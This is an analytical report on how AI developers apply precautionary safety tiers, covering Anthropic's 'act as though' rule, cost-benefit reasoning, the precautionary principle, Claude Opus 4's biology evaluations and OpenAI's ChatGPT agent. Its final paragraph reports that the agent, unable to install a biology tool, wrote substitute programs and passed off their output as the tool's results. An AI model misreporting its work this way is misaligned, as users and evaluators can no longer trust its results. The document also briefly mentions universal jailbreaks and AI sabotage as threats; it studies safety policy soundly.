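These three findings are easy to confuse with one another or with the decision. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical news report on the release of Claude Opus 4, described the company's announcement as being about the model "reaching ASL-3", then explained that Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. Both statements can be true because ASL-3 is a set of safeguards, not a kind of model. But a reader could easily take "reaching ASL-3" to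 mean that tests had found a dangerous ability.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections. It could not conclude the same about Claude Opus 4, which it released later, so it treated that model as over the threshold. OpenAI at first could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. After more tests, it said the model had reached that level.

"Not ruled out" can describe a model below a threshold as well as one well above it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even after a moderately resourced group had improved it, barring surprisingly large improvements. Anthropic wanted this margin because a customer might fine-tune the model, or a thief might steal it and improve it over the following months. A model could therefore be below the threshold when tested and still not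 be ruled out. If the tests were saturated, the developer might be unable to distinguish it from a model well over the threshold.

### The steps of the rule

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic began the process when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. Staff then aimed to complete a full assessment and reach a decision within about a month. To keep the model under ASL-2, they had to write a Capability Report arguing that it was sufficiently far from the capability threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to accept the argument.

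If a model was not shown to be below the Capability Threshold, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The company then had to upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards that the threshold called for and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. It could do both in parallel. For each safeguard standard, staff wrote a Safeguards Report arguing that the company met it. The same two officers decided whether it did, and they had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. If the case for the safeguards failed, Anthropic had to restrict the model's release and the training of more capable models.

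The policy allowed Anthropic to release a model in only two cases. In the first, the model was far enough below the thresholds for ASL-2 to apply. In the second, the model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and ruled out that the model had reached the next thresholds up. The policy had no category for a model whose status was unclear, so the "act as though" rule required Anthropic to treat any such model as if it had crossed a threshold.

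This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a company has to add safeguards only when someone demonstrates a danger, it benefits from weak tests. Under Anthropic's rule, the company needs good evidence to keep the lighter protections, so it has a reason to improve its tests, provided that the safeguards cost it more than better tests would.

In a footnote to the rule, Anthropic predicted "a substantial period" in which models would be "not demonstrably close" to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk. By February 2026, nine months after it first used the rule, Anthropic was describing such a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its quick tests had become saturated.

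The footnote also said that Anthropic would "choose" to add the safeguards, whereas the main text made them compulsory. Anthropic repeated the ambiguity when it first applied the rule. Its announcement said that the policy required the higher standard for any model not yet shown to be far enough below a threshold, but also that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". A company can drop voluntary safeguards whenever it likes, but it can drop compulsory ones only after showing that the model is far enough below the threshold.

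### Why the developer must rule out the next tier

The safeguards in each tier are meant to stop particular attackers. ASL-3 security is not meant to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Version 2.2 justified excluding them on the ground that the follow-up assessment should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. If the assessment cannot confirm this, the justification fails, and the company may be relying on security that was not meant to stop states to protect a model that is useful to a state weapons programme.

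Higher thresholds are usually easier to rule out because a model is further from reaching them. But many of the same tests are used for both higher and lower thresholds, and a saturated test helps little with either. Each generation of models also comes closer to the higher thresholds. For Claude Opus 4.6, the case that the model was below CBRN-4 depended largely on two trials with trained biologists and on expert judgement of the results.

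If Anthropic had been unable to rule out CBRN-4 for that model, the same reasoning would have required ASL-4 safeguards, but version 2.2 left their content to "a future update". Neither ground for release would have applied, and strengthening the existing safeguards would not have fixed this. In March 2025 Anthropic had added CBRN-4 to the policy and promised to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. These changes set a point at which the company would stop, but did not specify what would allow it to start again.

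Evaluators therefore face much more pressure in the follow-up assessment than in the first. If they cannot rule out CBRN-3, the company has to pay for filters and better security, but if they cannot rule out CBRN-4, it cannot launch the model. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic could write its sabotage report instead, but it had no such alternative for CBRN-4.

Writing the next standard would solve only part of the problem. If tests cannot show whether a model has passed the next threshold, the rule moves it up a tier regardless of its actual capabilities. If the threshold after that is equally hard to test, the model moves up again. The top tier may require safeguards that no company can provide. A RAND report on the security of model weights, cited by Anthropic, describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

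Anthropic responded by changing the policy in February 2026. It said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and bases the recommendations on "a strong argument" for safety rather than on safety levels.

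The new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons shows the effect of the change. A model reaches it when a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protections that would hold against well-resourced attackers, with security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider set of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It does not commit to meeting the recommended industry standard unilaterally, so failing to rule out that a model has reached the higher threshold no longer automatically blocks its release.

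*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal rather than official account of the policy's rewrite, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some readers. It also correctly said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. This limits how much assurance any rule of this kind can give, especially since a company is most likely to revise such a rule when following it would mean stopping.

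### When safeguards are worth their cost

Simple arithmetic shows why a developer might add safeguards to a model that is probably harmless. Let p be the chance that the model is over the threshold, and L the expected loss to society if it is over and the developer releases it unprotected. Let r be the share of that loss that the safeguards would avert, and C what the safeguards cost, including the cost to users. Without safeguards the expected loss is pL. With them it is C + p(1 − r)L. The safeguards are worth having when

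p > C / (rL)

In an invented example, safeguards cost $10 million and avert 80% of a $2 billion loss. They pay for themselves if the probability that the model is over the threshold is more than 10 / (0.8 × 2,000) = 0.00625, or one in 160.

The model in the earlier example passed a fairly good test but still had about an 8% chance of being dangerous. At that probability, the expected loss without safeguards is $160 million, and safeguards costing $10 million avert $128 million of it. On these numbers, even a model that has passed its test should have the safeguards. It would have to pass four such tests, with unrelated errors, before the chance fell below the break-even point. A policy therefore has good reason to demand strong evidence before a model keeps the lighter protections.

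The calculation changes if a company counts only its own losses. If it would bear 1% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, then L falls to $20 million and the break-even point rises to 62.5%. At p = 8%, the company would have no financial reason to add the safeguards. A rule adopted in advance can help because it stops the company from redoing the calculation in its own favour at each launch.

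Some risk remains with the safeguards in place. At p = 8%, this residual risk is 0.08 × 0.2 × $2 billion, or $32 million. The comparison so far has been between releasing the model with and without safeguards, but the developer could also withhold it. To justify a release, the benefits of having the model in use must exceed the cost of the safeguards plus the residual risk, a total of $42 million here.

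| Option | Net value if the benefits are $100 million | Net value if the benefits are $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | −$60 million | −$130 million |
| Release with safeguards | +$58 million | −$12 million |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

The safeguards improve the outcome by $118 million in both columns, but in the right-hand column the developer should still not release the model. A company that says it has added strong protections as a precaution has therefore given a reason to prefer a protected release to an unprotected one, but it still has to explain why it should release the model at all.

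Larger losses strengthen the case for safeguards and weaken the case for release. If L were $200 billion, the break-even point would fall to about one in 16,000, but the residual risk at p = 8% would be $3.2 billion. The chance that the model has also passed the next threshold can matter even more. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model would also help a state weapons programme, causing an additional loss of $20 billion, and that safeguards built to stop amateurs would avert only a tenth of that loss. This would add $180 million to the residual risk, more than five times the original $32 million.

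Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require a comparison of risks and benefits for each model. Anthropic said that it had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier development when it wrote the standards, and a model that met them could go ahead. Version 3.4 addresses release more directly by requiring Anthropic to state in its regular Risk Reports whether it believes that the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks. However, Anthropic makes this judgement itself and profits from releasing the models, although the policy also provides for outside reviewers to examine the reports.

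### The precautionary principle

Nobody has reliable values for p, L or r. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about how to act against serious dangers that science has not established, mostly environmental ones. The precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not wait for proof before acting, has a forerunner in German environmental policy of the 1970s. The Rio Declaration of 1992 gives a mild version, saying that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A group of scientists, officials and activists went further in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, which places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

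The best-known objection is in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003). He accepts the weak versions of the principle as sensible but close to truisms, since no reasonable person needs to be certain of a fire before buying a smoke alarm. The strong version calls for regulation wherever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Sunstein argues that this version gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A rule against any step that might do serious harm would therefore forbid both the activity and its regulation. For example, strict testing of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs, but it also delays drugs that would have saved some of them. Similarly, a ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

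Anthropic's rule resembles several versions of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein classifies using a scheme from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. One version requires a margin of safety. Another requires the best available technology for any activity that might do substantial harm, unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk. The strictest version prohibits the activity unless they can show this. The headroom in Anthropic's tests is a margin of safety. Anthropic also requires ASL-3 safeguards unless it can show that a model is far enough below the threshold, which is much like the technology requirement. The rule becomes a prohibition when the next tier is undefined and the developer cannot rule out that the model belongs in it.

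Sunstein's objection has little force against the safeguards. A filter that blocks some questions about biology may do harm, for example by slowing a vaccine researcher, but the developer can estimate that harm and narrow the filter. The objection is stronger against prohibition. Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote the policy, reasoning that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. This risk is real, but a company can make the same argument about almost any burdensome safeguard, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

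In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein does support precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, partly because politicians tend to delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Provisional protections fit this description fairly well, because the developer pays for safeguards now and can still tighten, relax or withdraw access as it learns more. It loses much of that ability if someone steals the model weights, so the argument is strongest for a tier's security measures.

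When probabilities are unknown, some writers recommend choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, reports a widely held view that a precautionary approach of this kind may be justified for technologies with a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which names AI as a possible case, warns that eliminating the worst case may be a serious mistake if doing so is costly or risky, or rules out very large benefits. Maximin also fits Anthropic's rule poorly. The worst outcome of a protected release is that the safeguards fail and someone uses the model to build a weapon. A developer that looked only at worst outcomes would withhold the model, unless withholding it could turn out just as badly. Anthropic's rule makes more sense as a judgement that the burden of the safeguards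 is small compared with the harm they are likely to prevent.

### A defence by proportionality

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, defends the principle against Sunstein's objection. He treats each version of it as a combination of three adjustable parts: how strong the evidence of a danger must be, how serious the harm must be, and what precaution follows. He requires the precaution to be proportionate, which he defines by two tests, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that, among precautions that pass the consistency test, less expensive ones are preferable.

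Anthropic's rule says that the company must apply the ASL-3 safeguards unless it can show that a model is far enough below the level at which it would significantly help people build weapons capable of catastrophic harm. The rule's evidence condition is very easy to satisfy, and Steel's consistency test applies the same condition to the dangers of the precaution. The safeguards would therefore fail the test only if they themselves threatened a catastrophe that nobody can rule out. A narrow filter on weapons-related questions does not plausibly pose such a threat, but a long halt to development might, since it is hard to rule out that a less careful rival would take the lead. The test therefore supports the safeguards more clearly than it supports stopping development when the next tier is in doubt.

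Efficiency favours narrow safeguards, and version 2.2 had a small rule to this effect: if several interim measures would do, the company had to choose those that changed the customer's experience least. Proportionality in its ordinary sense also suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, which Sunstein considers the main task for defenders of the weak principle. Weak evidence might justify only more research, while somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify legal controls. Anthropic's rule is less finely graded, because a model that the company narrowly fails to show is not dangerous needs the same safeguards as one that clearly helps novices. Google's alert thresholds, which lead to an investigation and a response plan before a model reaches the critical level, are closer to what Sunstein has in mind.

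The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* objects that Steel counts the same harms two or three times, because cautious scientists assess the danger and cautious regulators then apply a cautious rule to their report. The same objection applies to Anthropic's process. Testers remove the model's safety training, assume capable attackers, and add a margin for later improvements, and the company then treats the model as dangerous if any doubt remains. A good answer is that each layer guards against a different error. Even so, the layers together will place many harmless models under ASL-3, and whether that is acceptable depends on how burdensome the safeguards are.

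The review also criticizes Steel for leaving "catastrophe" undefined. Anthropic has partly dealt with this. Version 2.2 set no minimum scale of harm for CBRN-3, but in version 3.4 the threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19.

Steel also discusses the argument from inductive risk in the philosophy of science, which holds that how much evidence a scientist should demand before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Critics reply that accepting a claim differs from acting on it. The "act as though" rule is consistent with that distinction, because Anthropic can prepare for a dangerous model without saying that it believes the model is dangerous.

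### Objections to the rule

That separation is also why many people suspect that the rule lets a firm avoid an unwelcome finding. Once the safeguards are in place, a developer gains little commercially from showing that its model can help people make weapons. It is easier to tell customers and regulators "We could not rule it out", and version 2.2 set no deadline for a definite answer. Obsolete reports that on the day Anthropic said the question was open for Claude Opus 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told *TIME* that the model had done better than earlier ones in internal tests at advising novices on biological weapons. The two statements are compatible, since a model can do better than earlier ones without passing the threshold, but they leave very different impressions.

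In the rule's defence, the protections are the same whether or not the firm reaches a finding, and a firm that had to prove the danger first would have a reason to look less hard for it. Anthropic also supported a laboratory trial to find firmer evidence. These points answer the objection for that model's safeguards, but governments and other developers with similar models still need to know whether the danger is real. A duty to publish the evidence on both sides would serve them better than forcing the firm to reach a verdict.

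The rule also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Filters for weapons-related content sometimes block legitimate questions, as Anthropic acknowledged when it introduced them, and those affected are likely to include biologists whose work helps to prevent disease. This inconvenience could continue for years if the uncertainty does. Developers can reduce it by keeping the filters narrow, and Anthropic allowed for versions with fewer safeguards for trusted users, provided that vetting and monitoring gave equivalent assurance. The safeguards could also be much more expensive than in the example and still be justified. If they cost ten times as much, the break-even point would rise to 6.25%, still below the 8% chance that the model was dangerous. Above $128 million, they would do more harm than good.

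Repeated precaution may also make thresholds less useful as warnings. If a company announces with every new model that it cannot rule out a danger, outsiders cannot easily tell when the danger has grown. Anthropic originally hoped that reaching a threshold would be an important moment for the whole industry, when it could use its evidence to urge other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it conceded that this had largely not happened. It had put the safeguards in place as a precaution, but its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by others.

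Most of this problem comes from the tests and would exist without the rule. A developer that waited for proof of danger would be just as uncertain, and would have weaker safeguards in the meantime. Outsiders could still learn something from repeated precautionary classifications if developers reported how the evidence had changed. This would include how much the case for safety now depends on safeguards rather than on the model's limited capabilities. Anthropic could do this in its Risk Reports, which it committed to publish every three to six months with some passages removed.

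## Claude Opus 4, the first model released under provisional protections

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on 22 May 2025. It put Opus 4 under ASL-3, a tier it had never used, and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Both models had gone through much the same tests, so comparing them helps show what Anthropic required before it would clear a model.

### A decision made in advance

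Anthropic kept its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at ASL-2 because it judged the model far enough below CBRN-3, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons and use them. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved somewhat on proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of real weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Opus 4, the company decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to put stronger protections on its next top model, even if it had not established by then that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they became compulsory, and it wanted to start early because it expected to revise them repeatedly.

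Anthropic decided in advance to give Opus 4 ASL-3 protections, whether its test results were good or unclear. The tests still had to show that the model did not need ASL-4, since Anthropic could not have released it otherwise. Anthropic made no such decision for Sonnet 4, so that model's tier depended on its test results.

Anthropic's system card for the two models describes how the company reached its verdicts. Staff tested several snapshots (versions saved during training), including some that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Different snapshots did best in different areas, so to be conservative Anthropic included all their scores in its capability report. A separate internal team criticised the report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The US and UK government AI institutes also tested Opus 4 before its release.

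### The bioweapons planning trial

The test most directly linked to the decision was a controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, including its extended thinking mode and research tools, but got no advice on how to use them. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

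Anthropic had derived two cut-offs from its analysis of the threat. The risk would stay acceptable if people with the model scored at most 2.8 times as high as people without it. A ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk.

The control group averaged 25%, people with Opus 4 63%, and those with Sonnet 4 42%. Anthropic reported ratios relative to the control group of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 3.7's ratio was 1.53 when Deloitte applied its updated rubric.

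Opus 4 was therefore inside the range that Anthropic had called acceptable. The company still declined to clear it, because the result was too close to the limit. This was sensible with groups this small. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points either way for both the control group and the Opus 4 group, and the ratio is very sensitive to the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score with Opus 4 would have given

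63 / 22 ≈ 2.86

which is over the limit. In a control group of ten, two people scoring 15 points lower would have been enough to cause this.

No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5, because scores can't exceed 100% and the control group scored 25%, making 4 the highest possible ratio. The alternative mark of 0.8 was attainable only if "raw uplift" means the score of the people with the model, since the difference between the groups could be at most 0.75. On its main measure, the trial could provide evidence that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it could not have produced a result that Anthropic would have counted as significant additional risk.

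Every participant, including those with Opus 4, had at least one critical failure in their plan, which was also somewhat reassuring. Anthropic noted that written plans are a much weaker guide to real attacks than it had assumed in its threat analysis, because an attacker also needs materials, persistence and hands-on skill. It kept similar cut-offs anyway, to be conservative.

### Results that pointed in different directions

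Another test consisted of two long virology tasks, built with help from SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, in which a model uses software tools to work through a complex process for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule out ASL-3 capabilities, a score above 80% would count as evidence for them, and anything in between would call for more testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, above the upper threshold, and 72% on the other.

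Anthropic wrote that these scores increased its concern, but it did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold. Both scores are based on a model's best result in five attempts, which is one reason for caution. An attacker who cannot tell the good attempt from the bad ones gets less help than such a score suggests. Anthropic made the same argument about a different biology test, where it preferred the average score. Still, 83% was above a cutoff the company had set, and it did not explain in its published account why it gave this result less weight than the other evidence.

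| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | As for task 1 | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 | Better on 17 |
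| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not achieved | Not achieved |
| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |

Three of these tests suggested that Opus 4 was below the threshold. On the knowledge questions, it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. However, people graded the answers by hand, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable. No model produced a workable DNA design that also got past screening. On the laboratory biology questions, Opus 4 was well below human level at interpreting figures, though search or bioinformatics tools, which Anthropic did not provide, might have raised the scores.

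The virology questions with images were of little use because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them, so Anthropic called the test saturated. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, examined whether the evaluations supported the ASL-3 decision and treated the same test as not yet saturated. The two organisations probably used the word differently. Epoch AI looked at how close models come to a perfect score, whereas Anthropic looked at whether they beat experts. A test can still separate stronger models from weaker ones after it has stopped being useful for ruling out a threshold.

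Expert red-teaming also produced mixed results. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models over three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. They also found critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

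The results are stronger grounds for refusing to clear Opus 4 than for finding it dangerous. The model was much better than its predecessor at long technical tasks, but it still made serious errors, and no test measured whether a beginner could use its help to make a working weapon. There were few results from other developers to compare with. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

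### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough in the relevant areas to need ASL-3. People using it in the planning trial did only slightly better, relative to the control group, than those who had used Sonnet 3.7. Deloitte's specialists found the two Sonnet models similar and Opus 4 clearly more capable.

Anthropic disclosed that the Sonnet 4 group in the trial used an earlier snapshot, which was probably weaker than the released model. This flaw is unlikely to have changed the result. The group would have had to average 70% to reach a ratio of 2.8, 28 points more than it did, and the gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 was only 21 points.

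The virology results are harder to reconcile with the decision. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle zone where Anthropic's scheme called for additional evaluation. The planning trial and the red-teaming can reasonably count as that evaluation. But Anthropic's report on the ASL-3 protections says that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the level of concern, which is too strong for a model that had passed the 50% mark on both tasks. The system card says, more carefully, that the model was below the threshold.

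The case for Sonnet 4 also depended heavily on its resemblance to Sonnet 3.7. That argument is fair if the earlier model was far below the threshold, but it becomes weaker each time a company uses it, because small improvements can add up to a large one.

### What Anthropic claimed about Opus 4

Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold requiring ASL-3, but could not clearly rule it out. It described the release under ASL-3 as "a precautionary, provisional action". It also said it had ruled out any need for ASL-4. If further evaluation showed that Opus 4 was below CBRN-3, Anthropic might remove or adjust the protections.

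The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, sounded more alarmed. He told *TIME*, as quoted in Obsolete, that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". The system card's account of incomplete plans and critical errors gives much less reason to expect such an attack to succeed.

The claim about ASL-4 is the firmest of the three, and it had to be, because the release depended on it. For biological weapons, Anthropic used three kinds of evidence:

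- **Computational biology.** On four of six tasks related to analysing and engineering pathogens, all the models were clearly below the level that would have raised doubts. On one of the other two, half of the new models' outputs were above it. Anthropic suspected that models had found or remembered published answers to some tasks, which would make them look more capable of original work than they were.
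- **Creative biology.** Opus 4 averaged 45% on questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, compared with 41% for Sonnet 3.7. The margins of error overlapped. Anthropic had no clear passing mark for this test and called it weak evidence.
- **Expert red-teaming.** One specialist spent two days trying to get help with novel weapons. The model gave some useful help in at least one place, but overall was about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safeguards.

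This evidence supports the conclusion that Opus 4 was little better than Sonnet 3.7 at the most advanced biological work. There is less direct support for the claim that it was far from being able to help a state weapons programme, and Anthropic described its work on ASL-4 threats as preliminary. That claim was still plausible, because the model made critical errors on tasks set for much less expert attackers.

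Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 could not do the whole job of a junior AI researcher. The model had passed one early-warning test by writing an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file in 15 of 46 attempts (33%), above the 20% cut-off. But it solved an average of only 16.6 of 42 difficult software problems, where the cut-off was more than half, and all the researchers surveyed agreed that it could not do the job. This finding was much less contentious than it would be for Opus 4.6 nine months later.

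### The dropped promise to define ASL-4

On the day of the release, Obsolete accused Anthropic of abandoning one of its earliest promises. The first version of the company's policy, from September 2023, included a commitment "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic was now operating a model under ASL-3, but its policy did not specify ASL-4 protections.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had been more specific, covering both the thresholds and the "warning sign evaluations" that would show when a model was nearing them.

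The dated policy texts mostly support Obsolete on the substance. The October 2024 revision redefined the levels as sets of safeguards, but the changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, recorded the end of the commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. Anthropic dropped that commitment about seven weeks before releasing Opus 4. Version 2.1 also added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, so the company was right that part of the next level now existed, but the tests and required safeguards still did not exist.

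The charge that Anthropic made the change quietly is only partly fair. The company explained its decision in the policy's public changelog. But on its web page about policy updates, Anthropic describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and doesn't mention the dropped commitment. Obsolete later amended its article to note that a linked document did discuss the change.

Anthropic could also argue that it had never reached ASL-3 in the original sense, because it had not found that Opus 4 was over the threshold. That may be a correct reading of the words, but it misses the reason for the promise, which is that a developer needs to know what would count as the next danger level before it deploys a model that might be approaching that level. Without the promised evaluations, Anthropic had to rule out ASL-4 partly with a creative biology test that had no passing mark.

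Obsolete also asked what a commitment is worth if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, explaining that the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That procedure makes a hasty change less likely, but it does not let the public object before the company withdraws a commitment.

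### The insider amendment of 14 May

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect eight days before the release and narrowed the security standard that Opus 4 would have to meet. The standard no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees, including any compromised by a state, who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. It still required protection against employees without such access.

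The main worry at CBRN-3 is that large numbers of people could get an unguarded model. Anthropic argued that a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the model. The junior-researcher threshold also requires ASL-3 security, but Anthropic argued that the main danger there is sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not generally depend on anyone stealing the weights.

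These are serious arguments, but they omit two ways theft could matter. A thief who published the weights would give a very large number of people an unguarded model at once, and an outside criminal who took over an employee's account would gain that employee's access. The standard still covers criminal groups, so how well it stops them depends partly on how much damage a trusted account can do. Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision" to a footnote, but whether it was minor depends on how many people have the relevant access, which the policy does not specify.

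The timing also raises the possibility that Anthropic could not meet the old standard and changed it in order to launch, but no published evidence establishes this. The policy allowed interim measures that gave equivalent assurance, so the company may have been compliant throughout, and the policy texts do not record when it concluded that it could not clear Opus 4. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections, it listed defences against more sophisticated insiders among the things it would continue to improve, which is consistent with the suspicion.

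Anthropic publicly explained its reasoning, but outsiders could not check whether it had met the earlier version of the standard. Anthropic would have answered that question better by describing how its security compared with both versions than by arguing that the old requirement was unnecessary.

### No final finding

At launch, Anthropic said that it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and that it might return the model to ASL-2 if not. It does not appear to have published an answer. Anthropic's log of policy updates, which runs to 26 May 2026, contains no final finding on Opus 4 and CBRN-3, although it records a decision on a different threshold for Opus 4.6. The company revised the Opus 4 system card in July and September 2025, but only to add a footnote, fix formatting and correct some figures from a coding test.

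Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that Opus 4.1, the next model in the series, was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4 under the policy's definition, so the company did not have to repeat the full evaluations, though it ran some automated tests voluntarily. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic had still neither cleared Opus 4 nor found it to be over the threshold.

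## Precautionary classifications at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

By 1 August 2025, about ten weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI had put extra biological safeguards on its new ChatGPT agent, and Google DeepMind had done the same with its new Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Neither company had shown that its model needed them. Both relied on different evidence than Anthropic and described their decisions in different words, and those wordings would not always lead to the same safeguards.

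### OpenAI's warning in June 2025

A month before its decision, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, that it expected its coming models to reach High in biology, the level at which a model gives real help to novices with basic relevant training. It placed o3, one of its leading models at the time, below that level. It had still put early versions of the High safeguards on o3, and had used the experience to fix problems in its filters and human review.

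OpenAI conceded that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and could not definitively predict misuse. It was investing in laboratory studies of novices doing harmless tasks, but did not intend to wait for the results, or for an attack, before deciding how much protection was enough. The next model's classification would therefore depend only partly on its test scores.

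### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, can browse the web, run code and work through long research tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the test results and states that the company decided to treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

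OpenAI justified the decision by cumulative progress. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and the new one was a little better. OpenAI believed that steps that looked minor alone could together carry a model over the threshold. This is a good answer to the worry that a company will clear a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High but not o3, because the two models' scores were mostly close.

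| Test | Comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology questions with images | Human average of 40% | Above 40%, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 questions on repairing faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | Best of OpenAI's models, but below both |
| Questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile PhD expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Between the two |
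| Long questions on five stages of making a weapon | o3 with browsing above 20% on each stage | Above 20% on each stage |
| 10 very hard biology questions that depend on literature searches | o3 averaged 1.5 correct | 4 correct |

ChatGPT agent's web access made some of these scores hard to interpret, because a model that finds the answer online may score well without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. OpenAI had earlier reported that a version of o3 with browsing scored 43% on the protocol questions, just above the median expert, but the figure fell after OpenAI removed more contaminated answers. Still, finding the right obscure paper is itself a useful ability when the threshold concerns helping novices, and ChatGPT agent had improved most at this.

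SecureBio, which wrote the last test in the table, found the agent roughly equal to o3 except on tasks that reward finding and combining many sources. It had chosen the ten questions partly because o3 usually got them wrong, so the agent's score of 4 against o3's 1.5 shows an improvement on that kind of question, not in biology generally. The agent also failed on 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually failed. Two other SecureBio tests were of little use because the agent's behaviour changed during testing, and it began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of doing long research. In another task, the agent could not install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results, which an expert might notice but a novice probably would not.

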